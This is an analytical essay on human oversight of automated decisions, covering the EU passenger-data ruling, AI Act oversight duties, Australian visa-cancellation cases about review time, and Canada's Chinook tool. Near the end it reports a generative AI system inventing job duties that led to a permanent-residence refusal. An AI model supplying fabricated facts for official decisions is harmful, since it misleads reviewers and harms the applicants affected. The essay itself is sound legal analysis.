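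The software compares passengers with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and tests their bookings against criteria the unit has set in advance, such as travel patterns that police associate with smuggling. If it finds a match, someone in the unit must review it individually "by non-automated means". The unit may pass the passenger's data to the police or another authority only after this review. That authority decides what to do, but it may not take a decision that significantly harms the passenger solely because of the automated processing.

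The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court in 2017 to annul the national law that put the directive into effect. The Belgian judges asked the EU court whether the directive itself violated the rights to privacy and data protection. The EU court upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly. It held, for example, that units may search only databases of people and objects that are wanted or under alert. It also held that the suitability of the system "essentially depends" on the human check working properly, because the software made so many mistakes.

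### Why most matches are wrong

According to European Commission figures that the judges cited, reviewers rejected at least five of every six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019. A letter from the EDPB, the board of the EU's data protection regulators, cites Commission figures for 2019 in which the software flagged 0.59 per cent of passengers and the units passed 0.11 per cent of all passengers on to the authorities.

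Out of a million passengers, that means 5,900 matches, of which reviewers forwarded 1,100 and dropped 4,800, or about 81 per cent. If the reviewers were always right and the software missed nobody, it would have wrongly flagged 4,800 of 998,900 innocent passengers, about one in 208. Software that is right about more than 99.5 per cent of innocent people can still be wrong in four out of five matches, because almost all passengers are innocent.

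As a rule of thumb, false matches outnumber correct ones when the percentage of innocent passengers wrongly flagged is higher than the percentage of all passengers who are real targets. Here the software wrongly flags 0.48 per cent of innocent passengers, while 0.11 per cent of all passengers are real targets. For half the matches to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one innocent passenger in 900. If there were only 100 real targets in the million, the same software would produce 48 false matches for every correct one.

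Some of the mistakes are simple. *Passenger data at German police* (2021) reports that the German federal police's matching system produced 78,179 "technical hits" in 2020, which staff had to recheck. Many hits come from similar spellings of names, and airline bookings often lack the date of birth that would tell two people apart.

The campaign group EDRi considers the five-in-six error rate ample evidence that the analysis is unsuitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime (*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*). The judges accepted that false matches limited the system's usefulness, but noted that it had identified some passengers who did present a risk. The error rate alone doesn't settle this disagreement, because a false match that an officer dismisses at her desk harms the passenger much less than one that leads to questioning at the airport.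 A high error rate is therefore easier to accept if the check is good. But a passenger whose match the officer confirms is only someone the police should look at, and the figures don't show how many of these passengers turned out to be criminals or how many criminals the software missed.

### What the reviewer must do

The unit must review every match individually, checking for discriminatory results as well as mistakes. It may pass on a passenger's data only if the review finds something capable of supporting a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. It may keep a record of a rejected match so that the software doesn't wrongly flag the same person again.

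Governments must lay down clear rules to guide reviewers, and each unit must set objective criteria for deciding whether, and to what extent, a match really concerns someone who may be involved in such a crime. The judges wanted reviewers in the same unit to treat similar passengers alike.

The unit must also document its processing, including the individual reviews, so that others can check whether the processing was lawful. Many claims of rubber-stamping fail for lack of evidence, and these records could provide it if they show what the reviewer considered, not just that she clicked a button.

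If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's result. In practice, this protects passengers whom the software wrongly flagged but does not help catch people it missed.

The judges also said that the units, their data protection officers and the national regulators must have the staff and equipment they need for their reviews. Of the four conditions for a real decision, the ruling therefore covers authority, information and, at least in general terms, workload. It barely addresses time. Belgian law gives the unit 24 hours to validate a match, but a reviewer can easily meet that deadline after spending only one minute on the match.

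Passengers must be able to understand how the software's and the reviewers' criteria work so that they can decide whether to go to court, though the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves during the administrative procedure. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, this seems to create a duty to notify people after a positive match. A passenger who never learns of the match can hardly decide whether to challenge it. Once a case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to do the same, except where state security is at stake.

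### Why the judges ruled out self-learning systems

The directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The judges held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. They added that such systems could make the individual review redundant, because it might be impossible to understand why a program had matched someone. They could also deprive passengers of an effective remedy, since passengers would struggle to show that a result was discriminatory.

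Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the exact scope of this ban debatable, and the two reasons for the ban lead to different answers. Suppose a police force trains a model once on past cases, tests and approves it, and never lets it change. Its criteria are arguably pre-determined, because nothing in the model changes without human approval, but the reviewer still can't find out why it picked out a particular passenger. The model is probably allowed if the ban depends on the word "pre-determined", but probably not if it depends on opacity.

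A reviewer can sometimes check the output of an opaque program, as the police operators in Cardiff could by comparing the two photographs. Booking records help a reviewer much less. If a program flags a passenger only as resembling past traffickers, she can read his itinerary and payment details, but she doesn't know which of them to confirm or rule out. She has to investigate from scratch or trust the program.

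An officer given an unexplained fraud score has the same difficulty, so this part of the reasoning applies well to AI in benefits and visa offices. The ban does not carry over, because the judges were interpreting one directive about air passengers. A language model could give the reviewer a reason for each match, which would help if she could check the reason against the record. But that reason may not be what produced the match.

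### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, allows machine learning in sensitive fields but requires that people be able to oversee it. Its rules for "high-risk" systems cover, for example, AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published the amended text in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

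Article 14 of the EU AI Act governs how the provider, usually the developer, supplies the system. The people overseeing the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output and stop the system. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. Assessors can't change the results of Australia's aged care algorithm, so an EU counterpart would probably fail this test if it counted as AI. Article 13 requires instructions that state how accurate the system is and, when appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups of people. South Wales Police had no such information about women and ethnic minorities.

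Article 26 applies to the deployer, such as a benefits office that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the people assigned to oversight must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". "Support" might include enough colleagues to share the caseload, but neither article specifies how long a person should spend on a case.

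The Act is also weaker than the passenger ruling in that it requires overseers to be able to intervene, but generally does not require anyone to examine each result. An authority could therefore have trained staff and a working override and still let most outputs through unread. That might breach the data protection rules on solely automated decisions without necessarily breaching Article 14.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces have the most obvious uses for such systems, so the exemption could remove much of the protection.

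Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine another requirement of Article 14, that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias. They believe it is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the duty falls only on providers, although the bias arises in the deployer's office, partly because of how that office is organised. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop a manager from demanding two hundred files a day. They expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on a system often requires knowing what the right answer was. They suggest that technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

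### When the AI Act duties apply

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by more than a year (Euronews, 2025). Parliament approved the amended law by 423 votes to 57 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

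The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets new dates for Articles 14 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in sensitive fields such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and so are further copies of the same model. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A benefits office that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before these duties apply.

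Officially, the duties were delayed because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. This is fair, since without a standard a provider can't easily tell how much understanding an overseer needs. Until the duties apply, claimants in the EU have to rely mainly on data protection law, including the *SCHUFA* ruling on decisive scores, and on national administrative law.

The amending law also weakened a more general duty that was already in force. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the new Article 4, they must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 will still require competent overseers once it applies.

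### Do written criteria make the review real?

One objection to the passenger data ruling is that it turns the human check into a second algorithm. After the software applies its criteria, a clerk applies another set, and if that set is complete enough to produce the answer, a program could apply it too.

For database matches this is often true and does little harm. If a wanted man and a passenger have the same name but different dates of birth, the reviewer rejects the match. This takes almost no judgement, but the check still works because she is using a fact that the software didn't have or didn't use.

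Matches against risk criteria are harder to review. Whether an odd itinerary justifies a reasonable suspicion can depend on facts the criteria omit, such as a funeral or a cancelled connection. The judges described the rules for reviewers as "guidance and support" for the reviewers' analysis, which suggests that reviewers must still reach their own conclusions. The judges also required the software's criteria to take account of circumstances that point to innocence.

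Whether the reviewer makes a real decision therefore depends largely on how the unit writes its criteria. If a form asks which innocent explanations she considered and why she rejected them, she has to think about the passenger to fill it in. If the form instead tells her to pass on anyone who meets three of five conditions, she is in much the same position as an aged care assessor, who enters the answers and has to accept the result. Lord Reid's test in *British Oxygen* is a sensible limit here too. The criteria can be very precise as long as the reviewer can act on something they don't mention.

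Leaving reviewers without criteria would probably be worse. Two officers could treat identical passengers differently, and neither would have to explain why. Criteria also help a junior reviewer who wants to reject a match, because she can point to the criterion it failed, and a court can compare her notes with them.

The passenger units' figures are good evidence that the reviewers weren't rubber-stamping, since they rejected most of the software's matches. But someone who has dismissed forty false matches in a row may dismiss the next one without reading it, even if it is correct. A high rejection rate can't reveal this mistake, but a unit could look for it by mixing matches it knows to be correct into the reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they reject. If the reviewers record their answers to each criterion, the unit can also see where they went wrong.

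## How long a decision takes (the Australian visa cancellation cases)

The EU's air passenger ruling sets out what a reviewer must check but barely addresses how long she should take. Australian judges have had to address time directly, because immigration ministers have cancelled visas very soon after receiving hundreds of pages about the holder. The judges had to decide whether the minister had thought about the case enough for his conclusion to be lawful. The mental-process test from *Pintarich* posed no difficulty, because these ministers had plainly reached a conclusion.

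### Two visas in one evening

Section 501(3) of Australia's Migration Act lets the minister cancel a visa if he reasonably suspects that the holder fails a character test and is satisfied that cancellation is in the national interest. A prison sentence of a year or more is one reason a holder can fail the test. Only the minister personally may use this power. He doesn't have to hear from the visa holder first, and a holder who asks him to reverse the decision can argue only about the character test.

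The Federal Court of Australia's *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017) concerned two men with past links to motorcycle gangs. Taulahi, a Tongan citizen, had lived in Australia since he was 12, and Carrascalao, who was born in East Timor, since he was seven. The minister cancelled their visas in the first half of 2016. At 4.15 pm on 14 December 2016, the court set the cancellations aside and ordered the men's immediate release.

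The department had expected to lose. Two weeks earlier, the minister's chief of staff had asked for urgent advice on how to prevent the release, and the day before the ruling an official told the prison holding Taulahi that the department would probably cancel his visa again and re-detain him. Both men were still in detention when the minister signed new cancellations about four hours after the court's order.

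Officials emailed the Carrascalao papers to the minister's Brisbane office at 7.37 pm and the Taulahi papers at 7.43. The two bundles came to about 700 pages. The minister signed Taulahi's cancellation at 8.18 and Carrascalao's at 8.25. Allowing five minutes to print and sort each bundle, the judges calculated that he had at most 43 minutes for both. If he finished with Taulahi before turning back to Carrascalao, he had 30 minutes for Taulahi and 13 for Carrascalao.

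### How the judges drew the inference

The minister accepted that he had to give each case "proper, genuine and realistic consideration". The phrase comes from a 1987 judgment about officials who apply a policy without being ready to depart from it, so it is closely related to the rule against fettering. To make it more specific, the judges borrowed from *Tickner v Chapman*, a 1995 case on Aboriginal heritage in which the chief justice said that considering a submission involves "an active intellectual process" directed at it.

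The two men had to prove that no such process had taken place. The judges said they would not make that finding lightly or without clear evidence. They heard no oral testimony and worked from emails, text messages and officials' affidavits. Some of this evidence existed only because the chief justice had ordered the government to explain why it hadn't released the men at once.

The judges first set out the least the minister must have done. He had to read the department's two submissions and the two statements of reasons it had drafted for him, decide whether he needed to look at the attachments, and fill in and sign several forms by hand. The submissions and draft reasons came to 41 pages. He could have read them at about a page a minute, but he would have had almost no time left for the other 650 or so pages. The department had asked him to consider all the material before deciding.

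The Minister had probably not started considering the cases early, because an official had told colleagues to show him only final versions. He knew something about both men from the earlier cancellations, but those were seven or eight months old, and this time he was not relying on the confidential information he had used before.

The draft reasons counted against him. He signed them without changing a word, and the statement that he had "noted", "considered" or "had regard to" some matter appeared in them repeatedly. The judges held that each of these statements should mean he had thought about the matter and formed a view, and that forming so many views would have taken him much longer than he had. They accepted that he might sincerely have believed he had fully considered the cases, but held that his belief didn't settle the question.

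Neither the minister nor his chief of staff gave evidence. Under the Australian rule in *Jones v Dunkel*, a court may draw an unfavourable inference more confidently when a party, without explanation, fails to call a witness who could have contradicted it. The rule can't fill a gap in the other side's evidence. Here the times already suggested that the minister had not properly considered the cases, and the court could infer this more confidently because he did not testify.

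The judges set both cancellations aside and stressed that they had not considered whether the men deserved to keep their visas.

### Eleven minutes or sixty-nine

Frederick Chetcuti came to Australia from Malta at the age of two and served 24 years in prison for murdering his wife. The minister cancelled his visa in March 2017 but later agreed that the court should quash the decision. At 9.16 am on 14 August 2017, staff put a new submission on the minister's desk, in a bundle of about 130 pages. At 10.14 a departmental lawyer told the minister's office that the court had made its order, and at 10.25 the minister cancelled the visa again.

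In *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019), the Federal Court of Australia considered how long the minister had spent on a visa cancellation he made at 10.25. He had 69 minutes if he began reading at 9.16, but 11 if he waited for the lawyer's email at 10.14, and he conceded that 11 minutes would not have been enough. Chetcuti represented himself before the first judge, who held that he hadn't proved when the minister started. On appeal, two of the three judges found that the minister had probably started after 10.14.

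The judges relied partly on the email in which the lawyer told the office that the minister was "now able to consider the submission". They also relied on the form the minister had signed, in which he stated that he had considered all the information Chetcuti or his representatives had provided about the possible cancellation. There was no such information, because nobody had told Chetcuti that the minister was thinking of cancelling his visa again. The judges thought that a minister who had read the papers properly would have noticed the mistake. The liaison officer also knew when the minister started reading, and the government could have called the officer as a witness but didn't.

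Justice O'Callaghan dissented. He thought it likely that a minister who knew the order was coming would read the papers while he waited, and he saw no connection between a leftover line of standard wording and the time spent on the rest. His point about the wording is fair, since careful people overlook boilerplate too. But the majority didn't rely on the wording alone, and only the government could have said when the minister started reading.

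*Chetcuti* followed a similar case, *Burgess*, in which a judge set aside a cancellation in 2018 after finding that the minister had spent no more than 15 minutes on it.

### When an hour was enough

The government cancelled Chetcuti's visa for a third time on 2 July 2019, the day he won his appeal. A different minister made this decision, and his adviser confirmed by email that the minister had spent an hour on it. Chetcuti argued that an hour was too short for more than 160 pages, but he lost.

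In the Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2020), Justice Bromberg rejected the government's argument that the only question was whether the minister could possibly have done the work in the time. If the time was too short even for a cursory reading, that proves the minister didn't consider the case. If there was time for a cursory reading, the court must still look at the substance of what he did to decide whether he considered it. The minister had a detailed departmental submission, and his reasons showed that he understood that Chetcuti had lived in Australia for 70 years. Bromberg considered the two errors in the reasons minor. One was about whether some material was confidential, and the other was about who had given Chetcuti a warning in 2012.

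Chetcuti's lawyer had sent new material about his remorse and his health more than two hours before the minister signed. An official emailed a colleague that it included "critical new information" and that the department needed to reconsider the matter. Bromberg inferred that someone had told the minister about the material, but held that he was free to ignore it because the statute let him decide without hearing from Chetcuti. The minister in *Peko-Wallsend* lost because he overlooked a mining company's correction, but the statute in that case required him to consider the harm to the company. A minister can therefore make a lawful decision after an hour's active thought about out-of-date information.

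### One hour and forty minutes

Victoria Po'oi, a New Zealander who had lived in Australia since infancy, lost her visa after she received a three-year sentence for kidnapping and other offences. A tribunal restored it in May 2024. On Sunday 2 June the minister overruled the tribunal under section 501BA, a similar personal power. His brief had 414 pages, and he recorded spending 1 hour and 40 minutes on it.

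In *Po'oi v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs* (2025), Po'oi's lawyers argued that nobody could have considered so much material in that time, so the real decision-maker was the unnamed official who had drafted the reasons. They also suggested that part of the brief had never reached the minister. Justice McElwaine of the Federal Court of Australia rejected both arguments.

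The government called two officials as witnesses, and Po'oi's lawyer cross-examined them. A liaison officer described how she printed each brief from the document system, checked it against the index and put it in the minister's office. She remembered the minister being "meticulous" that weekend. He put one brief aside until staff gave him a transcript of an audio recording, and he queried an attachment in another. This evidence was about other people's cases, but it made it harder to claim that he had signed whatever staff put in front of him.

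McElwaine inferred from the recorded time that the minister had considered as much of the brief as he thought necessary. The minister could rely on the department to sort the material and then choose which parts to read closely. Po'oi's lawyers conceded that the minister didn't have to read every word, but couldn't say how much he did have to read.

The case went to a three-judge bench later in 2025, and Justice Horan cited their ruling in the Federal Court of Australia's *XPLW v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs* (2026). He too rejected a complaint that a minister, who had taken an hour and 15 minutes, had not personally considered the material. But he quashed the cancellation on other grounds, partly because the minister had made it more than two years after the tribunal restored the man's visa.

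### What separates the cases

| Case | Pages | Longest time available | Seconds per page | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carrascalao* (2017), both men | about 700 | 43 minutes | under 4 | Set aside |
| *Chetcuti* (2019) | about 130 | 11 minutes | 5 | Set aside |
| *Chetcuti* (2020) | over 160 | 60 minutes | under 23 | Upheld |
| *Po'oi* (2025) | 414 | 100 minutes | 14 to 15 | Upheld |

Nobody reads a sentencing judge's remarks carefully at 15 seconds a page, so the judges in the last two cases weren't requiring the minister to read everything. The length of the file explains little by itself, since Po'oi's was more than three times as long as the file in the case the minister lost in 2019. What the minister had to consider matters more. In *Carrascalao*, the minister had to consider two men's cases and a 65-page judgment explaining what he had got wrong the first time.

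Having dealt with a case before made less difference than one might expect. The ministers who lost in 2017 and 2019 had both cancelled the same visas before, while the minister who won in 2020 was new to Chetcuti's case.

The quality of the summary mattered more. As in *Peko-Wallsend*, the judges in *Carrascalao* accepted that a minister may rely on his staff's summaries unless they are seriously deficient, even for a decision that only he can make. They added that summaries suit facts better than arguments, which can lose their force when someone else condenses them. If the staff write in the summary that the minister needs to look at a document himself, he can't ignore that. In *Chetcuti* (2019) the government's lawyers expressly gave up any argument that the minister could rely on the summary alone, and in *Po'oi* nobody claimed that the summary was inaccurate. The 2019 ruling might have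 been closer without the two concessions.

The government also became better at proving how long its ministers had taken. In 2017 and 2019, judges had to reconstruct the time from other people's emails. By 2024 the minister was writing the total time on the decision page. That is useful evidence, but it is the minister's own estimate, and ministers could respond to *Carrascalao* by recording more time without spending more.

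### Whether counting minutes means judging the merits

In *Po'oi*, McElwaine called the comparison of reading times a "dangerous pathway of merits review". A judge who says that a minister needed more time has to assume how fast the minister reads and which pages matter. The second assumption is more serious, because these powers largely leave the minister to decide what is relevant to the national interest. For example, a judge who thinks that a report on a man's rehabilitation deserved 20 minutes is already giving it some weight.

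The High Court of Australia warned about the same risk in *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022). An official had to decide whether to restore a man's visa after he claimed that deporting him would breach Australia's duty not to return people to persecution. As McElwaine noted, four of the judges held that a decision-maker must "read, identify, understand and evaluate" what the person has submitted. But they also cautioned that courts must understand labels like "proper, genuine and realistic consideration" in context, and must not let them lead to an "indefinite and subjective" assessment of the decision.

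The objection is convincing for the cases in the middle. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether 60 or 100 minutes was enough, and the minister won both cases. The objection is weaker at the extremes, because 13 minutes is too little time to consider a 370-page file carefully, whatever one thinks matters in it. The resulting rule covers only extreme haste, which is probably as much as a court can do without taking over the decision.

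The barrister Donnelly (2018) makes a different criticism in *Failure to Give Proper, Genuine and Realistic Consideration to the Merits*. He agrees that the minister in *Carrascalao* had too little time. But the judges rejected the men's other arguments partly because the minister had considered particular points, and Donnelly finds it illogical to hold that someone failed to consider a case as a whole but did consider parts of it.

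Donnelly is only partly right. Carrascalao also complained that the minister had paid only lip service to his solicitor's letter. The judges held only that Carrascalao hadn't proved this, not that the minister had read the letter carefully. The minister could have read a short letter in 13 minutes. Donnelly's criticism is harder to answer on another point. The men argued that the minister had never considered whether it was in the national interest to decide without hearing from them. The judges replied that his signed reasons showed he had, although they had just refused to take his other statements in the same documents at face value.

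### Sixty files in a day

Suppose an official approves 60 files a day that an AI system has summarised and drafted. If she works seven and a half hours without a break, she has 7.5 minutes for each file.

The first judge in Chetcuti's case said he had needed over 20 minutes to read a 46-page attachment, or about 2.3 pages a minute. At that speed, the reviewer can read 17 pages in 7.5 minutes if she does nothing else. If she spends two and a half minutes weighing the evidence, correcting the draft and recording her decision, she can read 11 or 12. A three-page summary and a two-page draft letter would take up five of those, leaving six or seven pages for the evidence. If the file is 40 pages long, she will read about a sixth of it. Reading all 60 files in full, at 40 pages each, would take her more than 17 hours.

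The benefits officer from the opening example, whose manager expects two hundred files a day, has two and a quarter minutes for each, which is just long enough to read the summary and the letter.

These averages wouldn't prove that any particular decision was unlawful. The official with 60 files might spend three minutes on each of 50 simple ones and half an hour on each of the other ten. A court would also expect a small payment to take less time than expelling someone without a hearing after 40 years in the country. The judges in *Carrascalao* relied on the seriousness of the decision as well as the number of pages. So a claimant would need to know how long the official spent on her own file.

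### What timestamps would prove

Case-management software could log when an official opened a file, which documents he looked at and when he clicked "approve". The claimant would have much better evidence than the men in *Carrascalao* did, if she could get the department to hand it over. If the log showed that the official approved the refusal 20 seconds after opening the file, or never opened the medical report, the department would need to explain how he had considered her case.

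The official may have a good explanation. She may have read the papers earlier, on paper or in another program, much as the government argued in *Chetcuti* (2019) that the minister had started reading before the lawyer's email arrived. An unopened report may not matter if an accurate summary covered it. The gap between two clicks is the longest time she could have spent only if the log covers everywhere she could have read the file.

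Long review times prove even less than short ones. A file that was open for 20 minutes may have been open while the official was at lunch, and someone who knows that managers monitor the log can leave each file open long enough to look like proper review. Bromberg's point applies here too, because having enough time to consider a case doesn't show that the official considered it. A log is therefore better evidence that a review was nominal than that it was real.

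AI drafting could also make her approval harder to defend. If the system writes a refusal containing 40 statements that she has "considered" something, she has 11 seconds for each. On the reasoning in *Carrascalao*, a department that lets software add such statements freely increases the amount of thought she claims to have given the file.

The ministers in these cases read briefs written by people. In *XPLW*, a departmental manager testified that a submission normally took two to six weeks to draft. Outside lawyers prepared the draft in that case, an assistant director checked it for accuracy, and more senior officials reviewed it before it reached the minister. The minister's 75 minutes were in addition to this work. In *Carrascalao*, the minister could have chosen "please discuss" on the recommendation page, and someone in the department who had read the file could have answered him.

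If a program reads the file and writes the brief, the official's 7.5 minutes may be the only time any person spends on the case. A court that let a minister rely on his staff's summary could reasonably expect more from the official, or at least ask who had checked that the program's summaries were reliable.

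## Volume and the cost of disagreeing (visa officers in Canada, benefit referees in Nevada)

The Australian ministers who cancelled visas dealt with a few people at a time. Canadian visa officers have so many applicants that their department built software to speed up the work, and Nevada's employment agency has turned to a language model to draft its rulings on unemployment appeals. In both places the official can still legally reach a different result, but doing so can take much more work.

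### What Chinook does

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 for temporary residence applications, such as those for study permits and visitor visas. According to IRCC's *Processing aids*, Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel and displays information from the department's main case system, whose screens can load slowly in offices with poor internet connections.

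Lawyers learned how the tool worked from an affidavit that the department filed in *Ocran*, a case about a refused study permit. Meurrens summarises the department's account in *Chinook*. An officer receives a batch of applications, sees several of them on one spreadsheet and can complete administrative steps for many at once. One part of the tool sorts each applicant's details into columns, and another offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt. The officer can open the applicant's documents while working.

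The law firm BCF (2024) wrote that over two million applications were in process across all categories and that officers often have only a few minutes for each. This is a lawyers' estimate, and the department has disputed similar ones in court.

Chinook doesn't recommend an outcome, so an officer has no recommendation to reject, but it makes some refusals easier to write than others. She can select a standard reason in seconds, but to address the applicant's own study plan, she has to read it and type something about it. CILA's *Chinook and Canadian Immigration*, from a group of immigration lawyers, reports that the refusal rate for Indian study permit applicants rose from 34 per cent in 2018 to 57 per cent in 2020. The timing is consistent with an effect from Chinook, but it is weak evidence, because the pandemic began in 2020 and the mix of applicants may also have changed.

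### The department's other systems and the federal directive

IRCC told Parliament in *CIMM — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022) that Chinook doesn't use AI or advanced analytics for decision-making, though the tool is often described as AI. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists processing aids separately from triage tools, which assign applications to officers, and from automated decision-making, which includes a model for visitor visa applications from overseas. The department built some of these models by applying machine learning to officers' past decisions. The models can find that a routine applicant is eligible, but officers make the refusals.

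Chinook is a spreadsheet with no AI in it, but it can still show a visa officer information that came from data mining. Another system, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, searches past applications for patterns associated with fraud and other problems. Officials can turn these patterns into "risk indicators", which Chinook then displays to the officer.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a Treasury Board policy in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for the systems it covers. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) describes this as a questionnaire for tools that make decisions or recommend them to people. The answers place a system at one of four impact levels, and the requirements become stricter as the level rises. Departments must tell people when they use such a system and explain the decision. At the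 two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload for that person.

The department says Chinook needs no assessment because it neither makes nor recommends decisions. That is debatable, because the directive's definition of an automated decision system includes technology that assists an official's judgment, and a list of ready-made reasons for refusal arguably does so.

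### The officer decided, so the court reads the reasons

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen, applied for a work permit to start an elevator business in Canada. An officer refused the application in March 2022, and Haghshenas argued that Chinook had made the decision. Canada's Federal Court rejected that argument in *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023). Justice Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, despite the department's position that Chinook isn't AI, but found that a visa officer had made the decision. He wrote that the court had to decide whether the decision was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used", and that doing anything else "would elevate process over substance".

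This was an easy case because the officer's notes discussed the salary Haghshenas planned to pay an engineer, his forecast of more than $540,000 in first-year profits and his failure to budget for a warehouse. Standard menu text could hardly have included those details, so the notes were good evidence that somebody had read the business plan.

Other applicants' general complaints about the software have also failed. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything. In a later case described in Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI*, a woman pointed out that the decisions on her and her relatives were largely the same. The court said different reasons would have been more suspicious, since the family had relied on the same documents, and that she had offered speculation rather than "clear evidence".

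Applicants do better when they challenge the officer's reasons. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) covers two successful challenges from 2023. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes were mostly standard wording that appeared to come from Chinook. The judge didn't object to standard wording, but he needed to see that the officer had thought about the facts, and he set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi*, the same judge set aside a refusal that barely responded to the applicant's study plan. He didn't find that Chinook had caused the failure, but if a tool gives an officer a truncated view of an application, the decision may be unreasonable.

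### Working notes the department deletes

The fullest ruling on Chinook is *Mehrara v Canada*, which the Federal Court decided in October 2024. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, wanted to study for a management degree in Canada. She had run a production business until the pandemic halted it, and she planned to start another. The officer refused, partly because it was "unclear why the applicant would choose to study" when she was self-employed.

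Justice Battista set the refusal aside because Mehrara had explained exactly that, and the officer hadn't said why the explanation failed. But the judge rejected the argument that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion. He gave no weight to the lawyers' estimate of how little time the officer had for Mehrara's file, because it rested on untested assumptions.

The lawyers also asked Battista to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that officers have considered all the evidence. This presumption resembles the American presumption of regularity, and Canadian judges defend it as a practical necessity, because officials would otherwise have to discuss every document. Battista kept the presumption but said it shouldn't be hard to overcome when the evidence is important, because the court can check whether the officer's reasons deal with that evidence.

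Chinook's records might have shown more. Officers can type working notes into it, which a user manual compares to a "post-it note", but each day the department deletes all the material the tool generates. Mehrara's lawyers therefore didn't apply for an order to disclose it. Battista held that they didn't need it anyway, because working notes show what an officer was thinking, which he considered "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to judicial review. The case file recorded no risk indicators for Mehrara, and the officer testified that she didn't know what they were. Battista did warn that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", especially where the department had flagged a risk.

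Australian judges treated the official's thinking as central in *Pintarich* and *Carrascalao*, while a Canadian judge asks whether the written reasons justify the result. An applicant who received a generic refusal is better off under the Canadian approach, since she can win without proving anything about the officer's thinking. But an applicant whose officer barely looked at the file and signed a well-written refusal is probably worse off.

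Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes from *Mehrara* that judicial review is a poor way to find out how government uses technology, and suggests access-to-information requests and new legislation instead. Information requests can't recover notes the department has already deleted, so the department would first have to be required to keep them.

### Generic reasons and invented ones

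Imran Ilyas, an entrepreneur from Pakistan, wanted to visit Canada to research a business in education services. The officer refused him, explaining only that his purpose was "insufficiently substantiated" and that the officer wasn't satisfied he would leave. Ilyas noticed that three entries in the case system were all timed at 4:47:48 pm, and argued that Chinook had decided the application alone.

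The Federal Court (2025) found no evidence for this in *Ilyas v Canada*. The system had recorded the officer's identification number, and Chinook lets officers carry out administrative steps in batches, so identical times may show only when somebody saved the entries. Ilyas still won because Justice Thorne could find no explanation of why the business purpose was inadequate, although Ilyas had sent financial documents and a letter about the school he managed. The government's lawyers suggested Ilyas should have provided an itinerary. Thorne agreed this might have been a valid reason if the officer had given it, but he refused to guess the officer's reasons.

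In *Bista* (2026), a case about a Nepalese student, the court again refused to let the government's lawyers fill gaps in an officer's reasoning (Carolino (2026), in *Federal Court remits case*). The usual remedy is a new decision by a different officer, who may well use the same software. The first officer doesn't have to redo the inadequate refusal, so the burden of a quick refusal falls on the applicant, the court and a colleague.

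Generative AI could weaken this kind of review, because a model can mention the applicant's school and savings as easily as a menu supplies a stock phrase. The first known case involved a different problem, apparently invented details. In February 2026 the department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist at McMaster University in Ontario with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, saying her job duties didn't match her application (Powell (2026)). According to the Toronto Star's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, the department described her duties as wiring control circuits and building robot panels.

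The letter included a notice that the department had used generative AI to support processing, that an officer had verified all the generated content, and that AI had neither made nor recommended the decision. The last statement closely matches the scope of the impact assessment, which covers tools that make or recommend decisions. But if an officer refuses someone based on facts a model supplied, it hardly matters that the model made no recommendation.

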